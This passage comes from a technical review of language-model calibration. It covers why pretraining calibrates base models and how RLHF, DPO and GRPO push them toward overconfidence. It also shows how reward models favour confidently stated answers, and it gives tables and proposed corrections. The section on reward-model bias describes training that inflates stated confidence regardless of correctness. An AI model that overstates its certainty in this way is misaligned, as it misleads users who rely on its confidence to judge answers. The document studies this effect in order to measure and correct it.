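The correction also has to lower the loss on new data. The older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their loss on the training images was a poor guide to their loss on new ones. Developers often train a language model on so much text that each passage is used only once, which keeps the two losses close. Supervised tuning also uses log loss but can still fail to meet this condition, as it did for InstructGPT, whose loss on held-out data rose during that stage.

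Kalai and colleagues derive a weaker result in a few lines. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply each of those probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale so that all probabilities again add up to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the log loss as $s$ changes has the size

$$\delta = \bigl|\hat{p}(A) - p(A)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat{p}(A)$ is how often the model generates a text in $A$ and $p(A)$ is how often real text falls in $A$. If the model generates such texts 40% of the time and they make up only 30% of real text, lowering $s$ a little would lower the loss. A model that has already made every simple rescaling of this kind must have a $\delta$ near zero. This constrains the model at only one threshold, however, and ECE covers the whole range of confidence.

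### From tokens to meanings

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem concerns a predictor that gives one probability for a yes-or-no outcome. Multiple-choice questions are close to that case, because the probability the model gives a letter is its confidence in that option. When a model answers in its own words, no single token's probability is the probability that the model will give a particular answer, such as Canberra, and training on tokens does not obviously calibrate that probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to such answers.

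Like Kuhn and colleagues, they sort replies into classes by meaning. The model's confidence $c$ is the total probability of its most probable class, and the model counts as right if that class is the correct answer. Sampled-answer confidence is an estimate of $c$.

Suppose that $c$ is 70% on some group of questions and the model is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its log loss by multiplying the probability of every reply in the top class by 0.64, whatever the wording, and rescaling the total to one. Its confidence would fall to 60%, and the average loss on those questions would fall by about 0.02 nats. In general, a correction of this kind turns the probability of a reply $z$ to a question $x$ into

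$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top class,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the correction at each level of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over these classes if and only if no choice of $\tau$ between −1 and 1 lowers its log loss. As one begins to apply the correction, the slope of the loss is $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)(c - a)]$, where $a$ is 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. The slope can be zero for every $\tau$ only if the average of $a$ equals $c$ at each level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. Because the loss is convex, a correction that does not help when it is tiny does not help at any size. The proof is complete, and it works for any rule that sorts replies into classes.

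The rest of the argument is a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that by the end of pretraining a base model has already made any loss-reducing change it could easily learn. An earlier theorem by some of the same researchers partly supports this assumption. It establishes something similar for a family of networks slightly larger than the corrections require, but only if training finds the family's lowest-loss member.

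It remains to say which changes are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot reweight whole replies directly. It has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\, g$$

and rescale. Here $g$ is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up in the top class. In the next table, the invented model is 70% confident that the capital of Australia is Canberra and needs to come down to 60%.

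| First token | Probability before | Chance of ending at Canberra | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can" | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

An opening "The" does not determine the city, so the probability of "The" stays the same, and the model makes the rest of the correction when it reaches the name. This requires the model to estimate $g$ at every step and its overall confidence before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the corrected probabilities from those estimates, but not that training would produce the circuit.

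A base model should therefore be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can test this condition without an answer key because the model doesn't have to know which answer is correct. Direct answers to factual questions should usually meet the condition. When the model solves hard mathematics problems by chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before the answer, it should often fail the condition because it can't tell in advance where the reasoning will lead.

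### Tests on base and chat models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA was designed to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GSM8K consists of school word problems in mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly of competition-level problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets only, after a chain of thought.

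For each question, the researchers drew 50 replies at a temperature of 1. They grouped mathematical answers by final result and used another language model to group factual ones. Confidence was the share of replies in the largest group. Both base and chat models received five solved examples, which avoids a weakness in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where only the base models had examples. The prompts still differed because the chat models used their chat templates.

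Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

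With chain of thought, the base models became underconfident on both mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics alone did not cause the underconfidence. The chat models, also using chain of thought, were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

The test scores only the most common answer, which changes what underconfidence means here. Suppose 50 chains of thought reach the right answer 30 times and 20 different wrong answers once each. Confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy approaches 100% while confidence stays close to 60%, and the model looks severely underconfident. But someone who saw only one reply to each problem would get a right answer about 60% of the time, so 60% would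 be the appropriate confidence for them.

The result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that written explanations made base Llama models overconfident. But they used different tasks and a different measure, the model's confidence in an answer after it had written one explanation. A model can be nearly certain of its answer after each explanation and still reach different answers on different attempts.

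Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Huang and colleagues had tested the same Mistral-to-Zephyr sequence, but longer answers at each stage made their token scores hard to compare. Nakkiran and colleagues largely avoided that problem by grouping replies by meaning, so their comparison is better evidence that DPO caused most of the miscalibration in this case. However, it covers only one sequence of models, and Tülu 3's confident errors had already increased after SFT, which uses log loss, as pretraining does.

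The most direct test of the theory checked whether base models could predict their own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They sampled 50 answers from the base model to each GSM8K question and trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately, right or wrong. In the chain-of-thought condition, the adapter had to give the answer that the base model would have reached by reasoning, without writing out the reasoning. The researchers then compared the adapter's distribution with the base model's on 2,000 held-out questions using the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

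Where the adapter matched the base model closely, the base model was well calibrated. The mismatch and the calibration error were both large with chain of thought, and also for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Without that last case, the pattern could simply reflect a difference between reasoning and direct answers. But the test had only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family on one dataset, so it cannot settle whether self-prediction is what matters. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that others had already reported versions of their main findings, so the theory fits a pattern that was partly known in advance, which is weaker support than a successful prediction of something new.

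### Unfamiliar questions and other kinds of confidence

Strictly, the theory applies only to questions drawn from the model's training distribution. Models are not pretrained on individual test sets such as GSM8K, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on each one. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions, and say that miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest base models were well calibrated on it. Since either result is consistent with the theory, TruthfulQA cannot count as evidence for it until someone can specify in advance which questions are too unlike the training data.

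The theory does not cover stated confidence either. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), dynomight asked the chat version of GPT-4 for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market. Events it gave 20% happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave 80% happened about 60–75% of the time. In the comments, dynomight asked whether log loss explained why base models do better and why RLHF destroyed their calibration. A commenter, Sune, objected that calibrated token prediction would make the model write "70%" as often as people write it in that context, whether or not 70% of those events happen. Another commenter added that if people usually round probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that predicts their writing accurately will round too. dynomight accepted the objection. It doesn't apply to sampled-answer confidence,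 which comes from the answers themselves and not from a number in the text.

Base models can also become miscalibrated when they generate long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated in this sense, and higher entropy than log loss indicates underconfidence. They tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and code, generating up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose above the log loss as the generated text grew longer. During pretraining a model always continues human text, but when it generates it has to continue its own, so small errors accumulate.

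Larger models did little better on ordinary text. At a typical rate of improvement, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. In theory, applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens would correct the error. But computing this correction would require a sum over every possible text, so no model can easily learn it. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' condition that training should remove only the errors a model can easily learn to correct. Accumulated errors might also contribute to base models' underconfidence when they use chain of thought, though neither group tested that.

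Chat tuning lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the log loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy became too low, although Cao and colleagues warn that the effect of size varied between model families.

### Why the drift is towards overconfidence

If later training no longer penalises miscalibration, a model's confidence could rise, fall or stay where it was. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but does not rule it out. They call overconfidence the expected result of maximising a reward, but none of their theorems proves it. Their chat models were underconfident on GSM8K with chain of thought, so confidence does not always shift in the same direction.

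Kalai and colleagues use a simple system to show that a departure from calibration, in their sense of a large $\delta$, can be desirable. The system answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does well-formed arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no factual errors, but it matches the distribution of ordinary text very badly. A well-calibrated base model, by contrast, has to make errors about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Chat tuning could in principle have moved models away from calibration by making them more cautious. An explanation of why it usually makes them overconfident instead has to cover how reward and preference training change the probabilities of particular answers.

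## How reward and preference training sharpen probabilities

One explanation for the usual drift towards overconfidence applies even when raters are unbiased and every reward is accurate. Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over replies, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. That policy usually gives its most likely answer more often than the answer is right.

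### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective of average reward minus KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

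where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For any two replies A and B,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

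Suppose a large group of questions look alike to a model. It gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and each answer is right as often as the model gives it. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55, which raises them from 1.5:1 to about 82:1. The tuned model then gives A 98.8% of the time, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

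| $\beta$ | Probability of the first answer | Share of sampled replies that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 59.8% |

The direction of the change does not depend on $\beta$. If a calibrated model prefers one of two answers, that answer also receives more reward on average, so training strengthens the preference. Only an even split stays the same. A model that starts out underconfident could become better calibrated at first. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues' chat models were still underconfident on easy mathematics with chain of thought, as their base models had been.

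Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, weakens the penalty. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, four rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ would end at the same 98.8% as one round at $\beta = 0.05$, because each round multiplies the odds by the same factor.

The calculation assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one, but real training stops short of the best. It also assumes that the model cannot distinguish between the questions in the group. A model that memorised each training question could learn the right answer to every one, which would justify high confidence on those questions. The formula applies where the model remains uncertain, including on new questions that resemble the group.

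### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Researchers disagree about how well the KL penalty preserves a model's uncertainty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few outputs, because $\pi^*$ gives every reply some probability if the reference model does. This is a weak guarantee for calibration. The model in the example meets it, since it still gives its second answer 1.2% of the time, but is overconfident by 39 points.

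*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse. On this view, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of their 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites.

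*Expected Return* proposes to fix this by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that frequent outcomes no longer gain from being frequent. The resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, the probabilities would be 60% and 40%, which are calibrated because the average rewards happen to equal the chances of being right. If a reward model's scores replaced correctness as the reward, the proportional probabilities would not represent the chances of being right.

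### Preference collapse

The reference model's biases add to the sharpening. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a case in which 51% of labellers prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model scores the first reply slightly higher, so a policy that maximises this reward without any penalty gives the first reply every time.

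A KL penalty avoids this but brings in the reference model's preferences. When $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's probability for the first of two replies is

$$p_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\; p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{ref}}\; p_{\text{human}} + (1 - p_{\text{ref}})(1 - p_{\text{human}})},$$

where $p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of labellers who prefer it. Suppose that share is 70%. A reference model that favours the same reply by 80 to 20 produces a tuned model that gives it 90% of the time. If the reference model favours the other reply by 80 to 20, the figure is 37%, so the tuned model goes against the majority. At 99 to 1 against, it is 2%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model practically ignores one side's opinion. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family does not help, and that stopping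 training early reduces the bias without removing it.

They also found that reference models were very lopsided in practice. When they drew two replies to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, one reply was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is the cause, since each token lowers a reply's probability. If so, much of the imbalance has little to do with how sure the model is of a fact.

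Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with $-\log \pi(y)$, whose average is the entropy of the policy. The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which reproduces the labellers' 70 to 30 split regardless of what the reference model preferred. They prove that no other penalty does this, apart from variants that add terms with no effect on the best policy. They require the probabilities to match labellers' preferences only for prompts without a single correct answer.

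Applying the method directly to OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, because the entropy term also favours the countless meaningless strings of tokens. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to replies that are reasonably probable under the reference model and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. However, it did not make the output more varied, as the reported entropy was 0.79, against 1.05 with the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their experiments are better evidence for the account of biased preferences than for a cure for overconfidence.

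### The growing margin in DPO

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. Its loss on each pair of replies is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected one's. The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, but it never reaches zero. If a pair always gets the same label, widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss.

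Conflicting labels stop the margin from growing, but the model can still become severely overconfident. Take again the group of questions where the first answer is right 60% of the time, and suppose honest, well-informed raters always prefer the right answer. The model cannot tell the questions apart, and across the group the first answer wins 60% of the comparisons. The average loss is then lowest at $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, a margin of only 0.41. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in log odds, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the log odds rise by 4.1. This raises the probability of the first answer from 60% to 98.9%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

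In this two-answer case, the tuned probabilities equal those of the calibrated reference model at a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, about 0.09. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a single temperature change corrected most of their RLHF model's miscalibration, although real training need not produce such an extreme temperature.

Huang and colleagues base their explanation on the case where the margin keeps growing. Their theorem covers a preference pair about a fact the reference model has not learned, so the model gives both replies about the same small probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is negative at every finite margin, so training keeps pushing the margin up. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network, not having learned the fact, lowers the loss by scaling up its final logits, the raw scores it converts into token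 probabilities. The gap between the top two logits would then grow without limit, and the entropy of the first token would fall to zero.

The first half of the theorem is sound, but it holds for every consistently labelled pair, whether or not the model knows the fact. The second half does not follow, because a model can widen the margin by making the rejected reply less probable. If both replies start at a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one falls to a billionth, the margin grows a great deal, but the 99.8% of the probability that is on other replies need not change. The gradient also shrinks quickly as the margin grows, so the limit is a poor guide to what happens in one or two passes over the data.

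### Where in the network confidence appears

Huang and colleagues looked for the predicted growth in the logit gap in Mistral-7B's internal states. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. In both the base and chat models, they compared right and wrong answers whose final confidence was at least 95%.

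Through the first 26 of the 32 layers, the top two logits stayed within 0.3 of each other. The gap then rose above 4 within about three layers, making the top token roughly 55 times as probable as the next. The final choice of token also settled late, at layer 28.4 on average for the chat model's errors and 27.3 for its correct answers. The base model's figures were almost the same, at 27.9 and 27.2.

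These measurements show where confident answers form, but not what chat tuning changed. Huang and colleagues selected only answers with high final confidence, so every group was bound to show a large final gap, and the gap's growth looked the same in base and chat models. Their appendix does report one large difference, a lower entropy in the chat model at layer 16, halfway through the network. This fits poorly with their conclusion that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers.

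In a separate test, simple classifiers were trained to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the network's internal state. At layer 16, they reached an AUROC of 0.753 on the starting Mistral-7B model and 0.774 after ten passes of DPO. At layer 31, the AUROC was 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after. Long preference tuning therefore raised the model's output confidence without removing the information in its internal state about whether an answer was right.

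### From training pairs to unrelated facts

The theorem covers only the pairs used in training, but the confident errors concern thousands of other facts. Huang and colleagues took their training pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot replies, and found practically no overlap with their test questions. So something learned from the pairs must carry over to other questions. A general scaling of the final logits would sharpen every answer and so explain this, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it directly.

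Several of their other experiments are also relevant. In each row after the first, the chat version of Mistral-7B had one more pass of DPO. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of dialogues with preferred and rejected replies.

| Training | Gap between top two logits on test questions | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| UltraFeedback, $\beta = 0.20$ | 3.79 | 1,595 | 0.370 |
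| UltraFeedback, $\beta = 0.10$ | 3.90 | 1,630 | 0.377 |
| UltraFeedback, $\beta = 0.05$ | 4.07 | 1,701 | 0.389 |
| HH-RLHF, $\beta = 0.10$ | 3.67 | 1,718 | 0.362 |

The UltraFeedback rows support the idea. As $\beta$ falls and the model can move further from the reference, the gap, the number of confident errors and the ECE all rise on questions unrelated to the training pairs. The changes are small, however, and at $\beta = 0.20$ the model made fewer confident errors than before training.

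A large training margin is evidently not needed for confident errors to increase. After training on HH-RLHF, the model made more confident errors even though its largest margin on the training pairs was 9.0, compared with 36.7 for UltraFeedback. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the logit gap. When Huang and colleagues continued training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, confident errors fell from 2,409 to 2,137 between the eighth and tenth passes, even though the logit gap kept widening.

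Preference tuning can sharpen answers to unrelated questions, but the margin on the training pairs is a poor guide to how much. The sharpened optimum is a better basis for the explanation because it does not require an infinite margin, but it does not cover questions unlike those in training either.

### Limiting the margin

If growing margins cause the problem, a cap on them should help. Huang and colleagues changed the DPO loss to

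$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\min(m,\, M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin reaches the cap, widening it further doesn't lower the loss, so the pair no longer drives the margin wider. The cap is lower where the reference model was less certain. In the main experiment, $M_0$ was 3.8 and $\gamma$ was 1.

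| Passes | Confident errors, standard → capped | ECE, standard → capped | Accuracy, standard → capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 → 1,591 | 0.282 → 0.279 | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 → 1,559 | 0.391 → 0.332 | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 → 1,480 | 0.410 → 0.363 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

After eight passes, which is unusually long training, the capped version made 35.3% fewer confident errors than the uncapped one. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. Even with the cap, the model made nearly as many confident errors as it had before DPO, so the cap mostly prevented additional overconfidence rather than reducing what was already there.

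Its effect on overall calibration is unclear. In this table, the capped model's ECE rises from 0.279 to 0.363 as training continues, while its accuracy holds steady. But another table in the same preprint gives an ECE of 0.362 after a single pass, which would mean that it barely rose.

Making the cap depend on the reference model's uncertainty also seems to make little difference. At the chat model's average first-token entropy on the test questions, the formula lowers the cap only from 3.8 to about 3.5. In a trial on 2,000 questions, there were 142 confident errors with a fixed cap, between 138 and 143 with the nine entropy-dependent settings, and 153 with standard DPO.

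### Checkable answers and chance outcomes

The 60/40 example applies directly to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because the reward there is 1 for a right answer. The training algorithm can also add to overconfidence. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

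Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested reward training on outcomes that involve chance. Each model had to state a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

The first test used invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and a minimal model that could choose any percentage from 1 to 99. GRPO trained it to answer 99% wherever the true rate was above one half and 1% wherever it was below. The second test trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. On suppressed genes held out of training, the GRPO model had an ECE of 0.292. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the standard deviation, had ECEs of 0.038 and 0.040. Removing the division from GRPO lowered its ECE to 0.036.

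Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 70% and the model samples two replies, "60%" and "80%". The reward for the 80% reply is 0.29 higher if the outcome occurs and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so on average the 60% reply scores very slightly better. Dividing by the standard deviation turns each pair of rewards into +1 and −1, whatever their size. The 80% reply then gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, so GRPO strongly favours it. The same arithmetic favours 90% over 80%, and so on up to the limit. The normalisation removes the heavy penalty for confident errors that made the score proper.

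Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in the calculated updates for a reward based on the Brier score. But their result does not explain overconfidence after ordinary training on right-or-wrong answers, because when every right reply to a question earns the same reward, the division changes how much the question counts, not which replies become more probable. Tülu 3's rise in confident errors during its last stage therefore needs another explanation, such as the sharpened optimum.

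### A policy and a forecast

A defender of reward training can reply that none of this sharpening is a mistake. In the 60/40 example, the user wants one answer, and the first is more likely to be right. A model that samples answers in proportion to their chances of being right gets 52% right, while the sharpened model gets almost 60%. On this view, 98.8% is how often the model gives an answer and should not be read as the chance that the answer is true. The gene experiment is consistent with this. Calibrated or not, the models classified 67% or 68% of the outcomes correctly when Bereket and Leskovec counted any probability above 50% as a "yes".

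The reply justifies always giving the better answer, but that does not require changing the probabilities. If a developer has the untuned model give its most probable answer every time, it also gets 60% right, and its probability for that answer is still a calibrated 60%. The sharpened model is no more accurate, and its probability no longer indicates the 40% chance of error. This matters when someone relies on the probability, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. For questions of taste or opinion, where Xiao and colleagues want replies to reflect the range of human preferences, even choosing a single best answer is open to dispute.

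A sharp policy can still give a calibrated forecast. In Bereket and Leskovec's task, the best policy for an outcome with a 70% chance is to output "70%" every time. The model's token confidence in that reply would be close to 100%, but the forecast itself would be calibrated. The forecast is part of the answer, and the reward depends on it. In ordinary preference tuning and training on checkable answers, the model usually gives no such figure, and its token probabilities are used only to select the reply.

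## Raters and graders that favour confident answers

Reward training can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers even when every reward is accurate, but chat models' overconfidence may also come from the rewards themselves. Training will push a model to sound sure if raters score a confident answer above an equally correct hedged one, and to guess if a test gives no credit for "I don't know".

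Even a small bias in the reward model can make a chat model hedge much less often. Suppose the reward model scores a plain statement 0.1 higher than the same statement with "I think" in front. Training to the RLHF optimum with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the odds of the plain version by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. A model that used both wordings equally often before training would then use the plain one 88% of the time, whether or not the answer was right.

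### How reward models score confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for such a bias directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They also added an instruction before the prompt to explain that the number was a rating of the answer's accuracy or helpfulness.

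They could then compare the scores a reward model gave the same answer when it had a high number attached and when it had a low one. In a harder test, they gave the rejected answer the high number and the preferred answer the low one. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Reward model | Preferred answer wins, no numbers | High number wins, preferred answer | High number wins, rejected answer | Confident rejected answer beats unconfident preferred one |
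|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 (DPO) | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM scored the rejected answer higher in 8% of pairs without the numbers and in 59% with them. Tülu 2, a DPO model whose implied reward serves as the score, had a much weaker bias.

Rejected answers are a better test of this bias than preferred ones, for which high confidence is often appropriate. But a rejected answer can be correct. Leng and colleagues print an example in which the rejected answer explains that detailing a car involves washing, polishing and waxing it, which doesn't warrant a confidence as low as 2. Some of the preference for high numbers may therefore be sound. Still, the bias appeared in every reward model they tested, and it persisted in a weaker form when they removed the explanatory instruction.

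*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested uncertainty expressed in ordinary words instead of numbers. It compared pairs of wrong answers in which only one began with an expression of uncertainty, and every reward model significantly preferred the direct one. This is a cleaner sign of bias because hedging a wrong answer is appropriate. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

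### From the reward to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested whether chat models state more confidence after preference tuning. They asked four published models to answer CommonsenseQA questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had only had SFT, and the other two were their counterparts after DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The SFT models gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned models mostly gave ratings near 10. The same happened on five other datasets.

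This comparison cannot separate a biased reward from other effects of preference tuning. The researchers ran a better test by training their own models, starting from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts did not ask for confidence. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated confidence number along with the answer.

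Leng and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA directly, for instance, its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 and its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. The published models in the earlier comparison were trained differently, which may explain their clearer shift.

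When the reward model could score the stated confidence numbers, ECE rose above the SFT level in 15 of the 24 combinations, including 9 of the 12 for Llama3-8B. On GSM8K without written reasoning, Llama3-8B got 10% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model would get the same figures by claiming full confidence in every answer. Once the biased reward applied to the numbers, it therefore seems to have pushed Llama3-8B's stated confidence to its maximum. The evidence for Mistral-7B is weaker because its ECE rose in only half of its combinations.

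### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. For each preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w, \text{high}) - r(y_w, \text{low})\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(r(y_l, \text{low}) - r(y_l, \text{high})\bigr),$$

where "high" and "low" are the added confidence numbers. The retrained model should score a preferred answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and a rejected answer higher when it comes with low confidence. The pairs came from twelve preference datasets, with roughly 2,500 from each. Where quality scores were available, the researchers dropped pairs whose answers were too close. In mathematics, for example, two answers may reach the same solution by different routes, and the loss would then reward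 low confidence in a correct one.

After this training, the Llama-3-8B reward model chose the low number for 62% of rejected answers, up from 6%. It chose the high number for 64% of preferred answers, down from 97%. When there were no numbers, it picked the preferred answer about as often as before.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward calculation. It removes the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from the reply and scores the rest. It then compares this score $\hat{r}$ with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores:

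$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns a reward of 5 with full confidence and 1 with no confidence. An answer that scores −1 earns −3 with full confidence and 1 with none.

The next table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without written reasoning. SciQ contains science exam questions, and the professional questions come from four MMLU subjects.

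| Dataset | SFT | PPO | PPO, confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Professional questions | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

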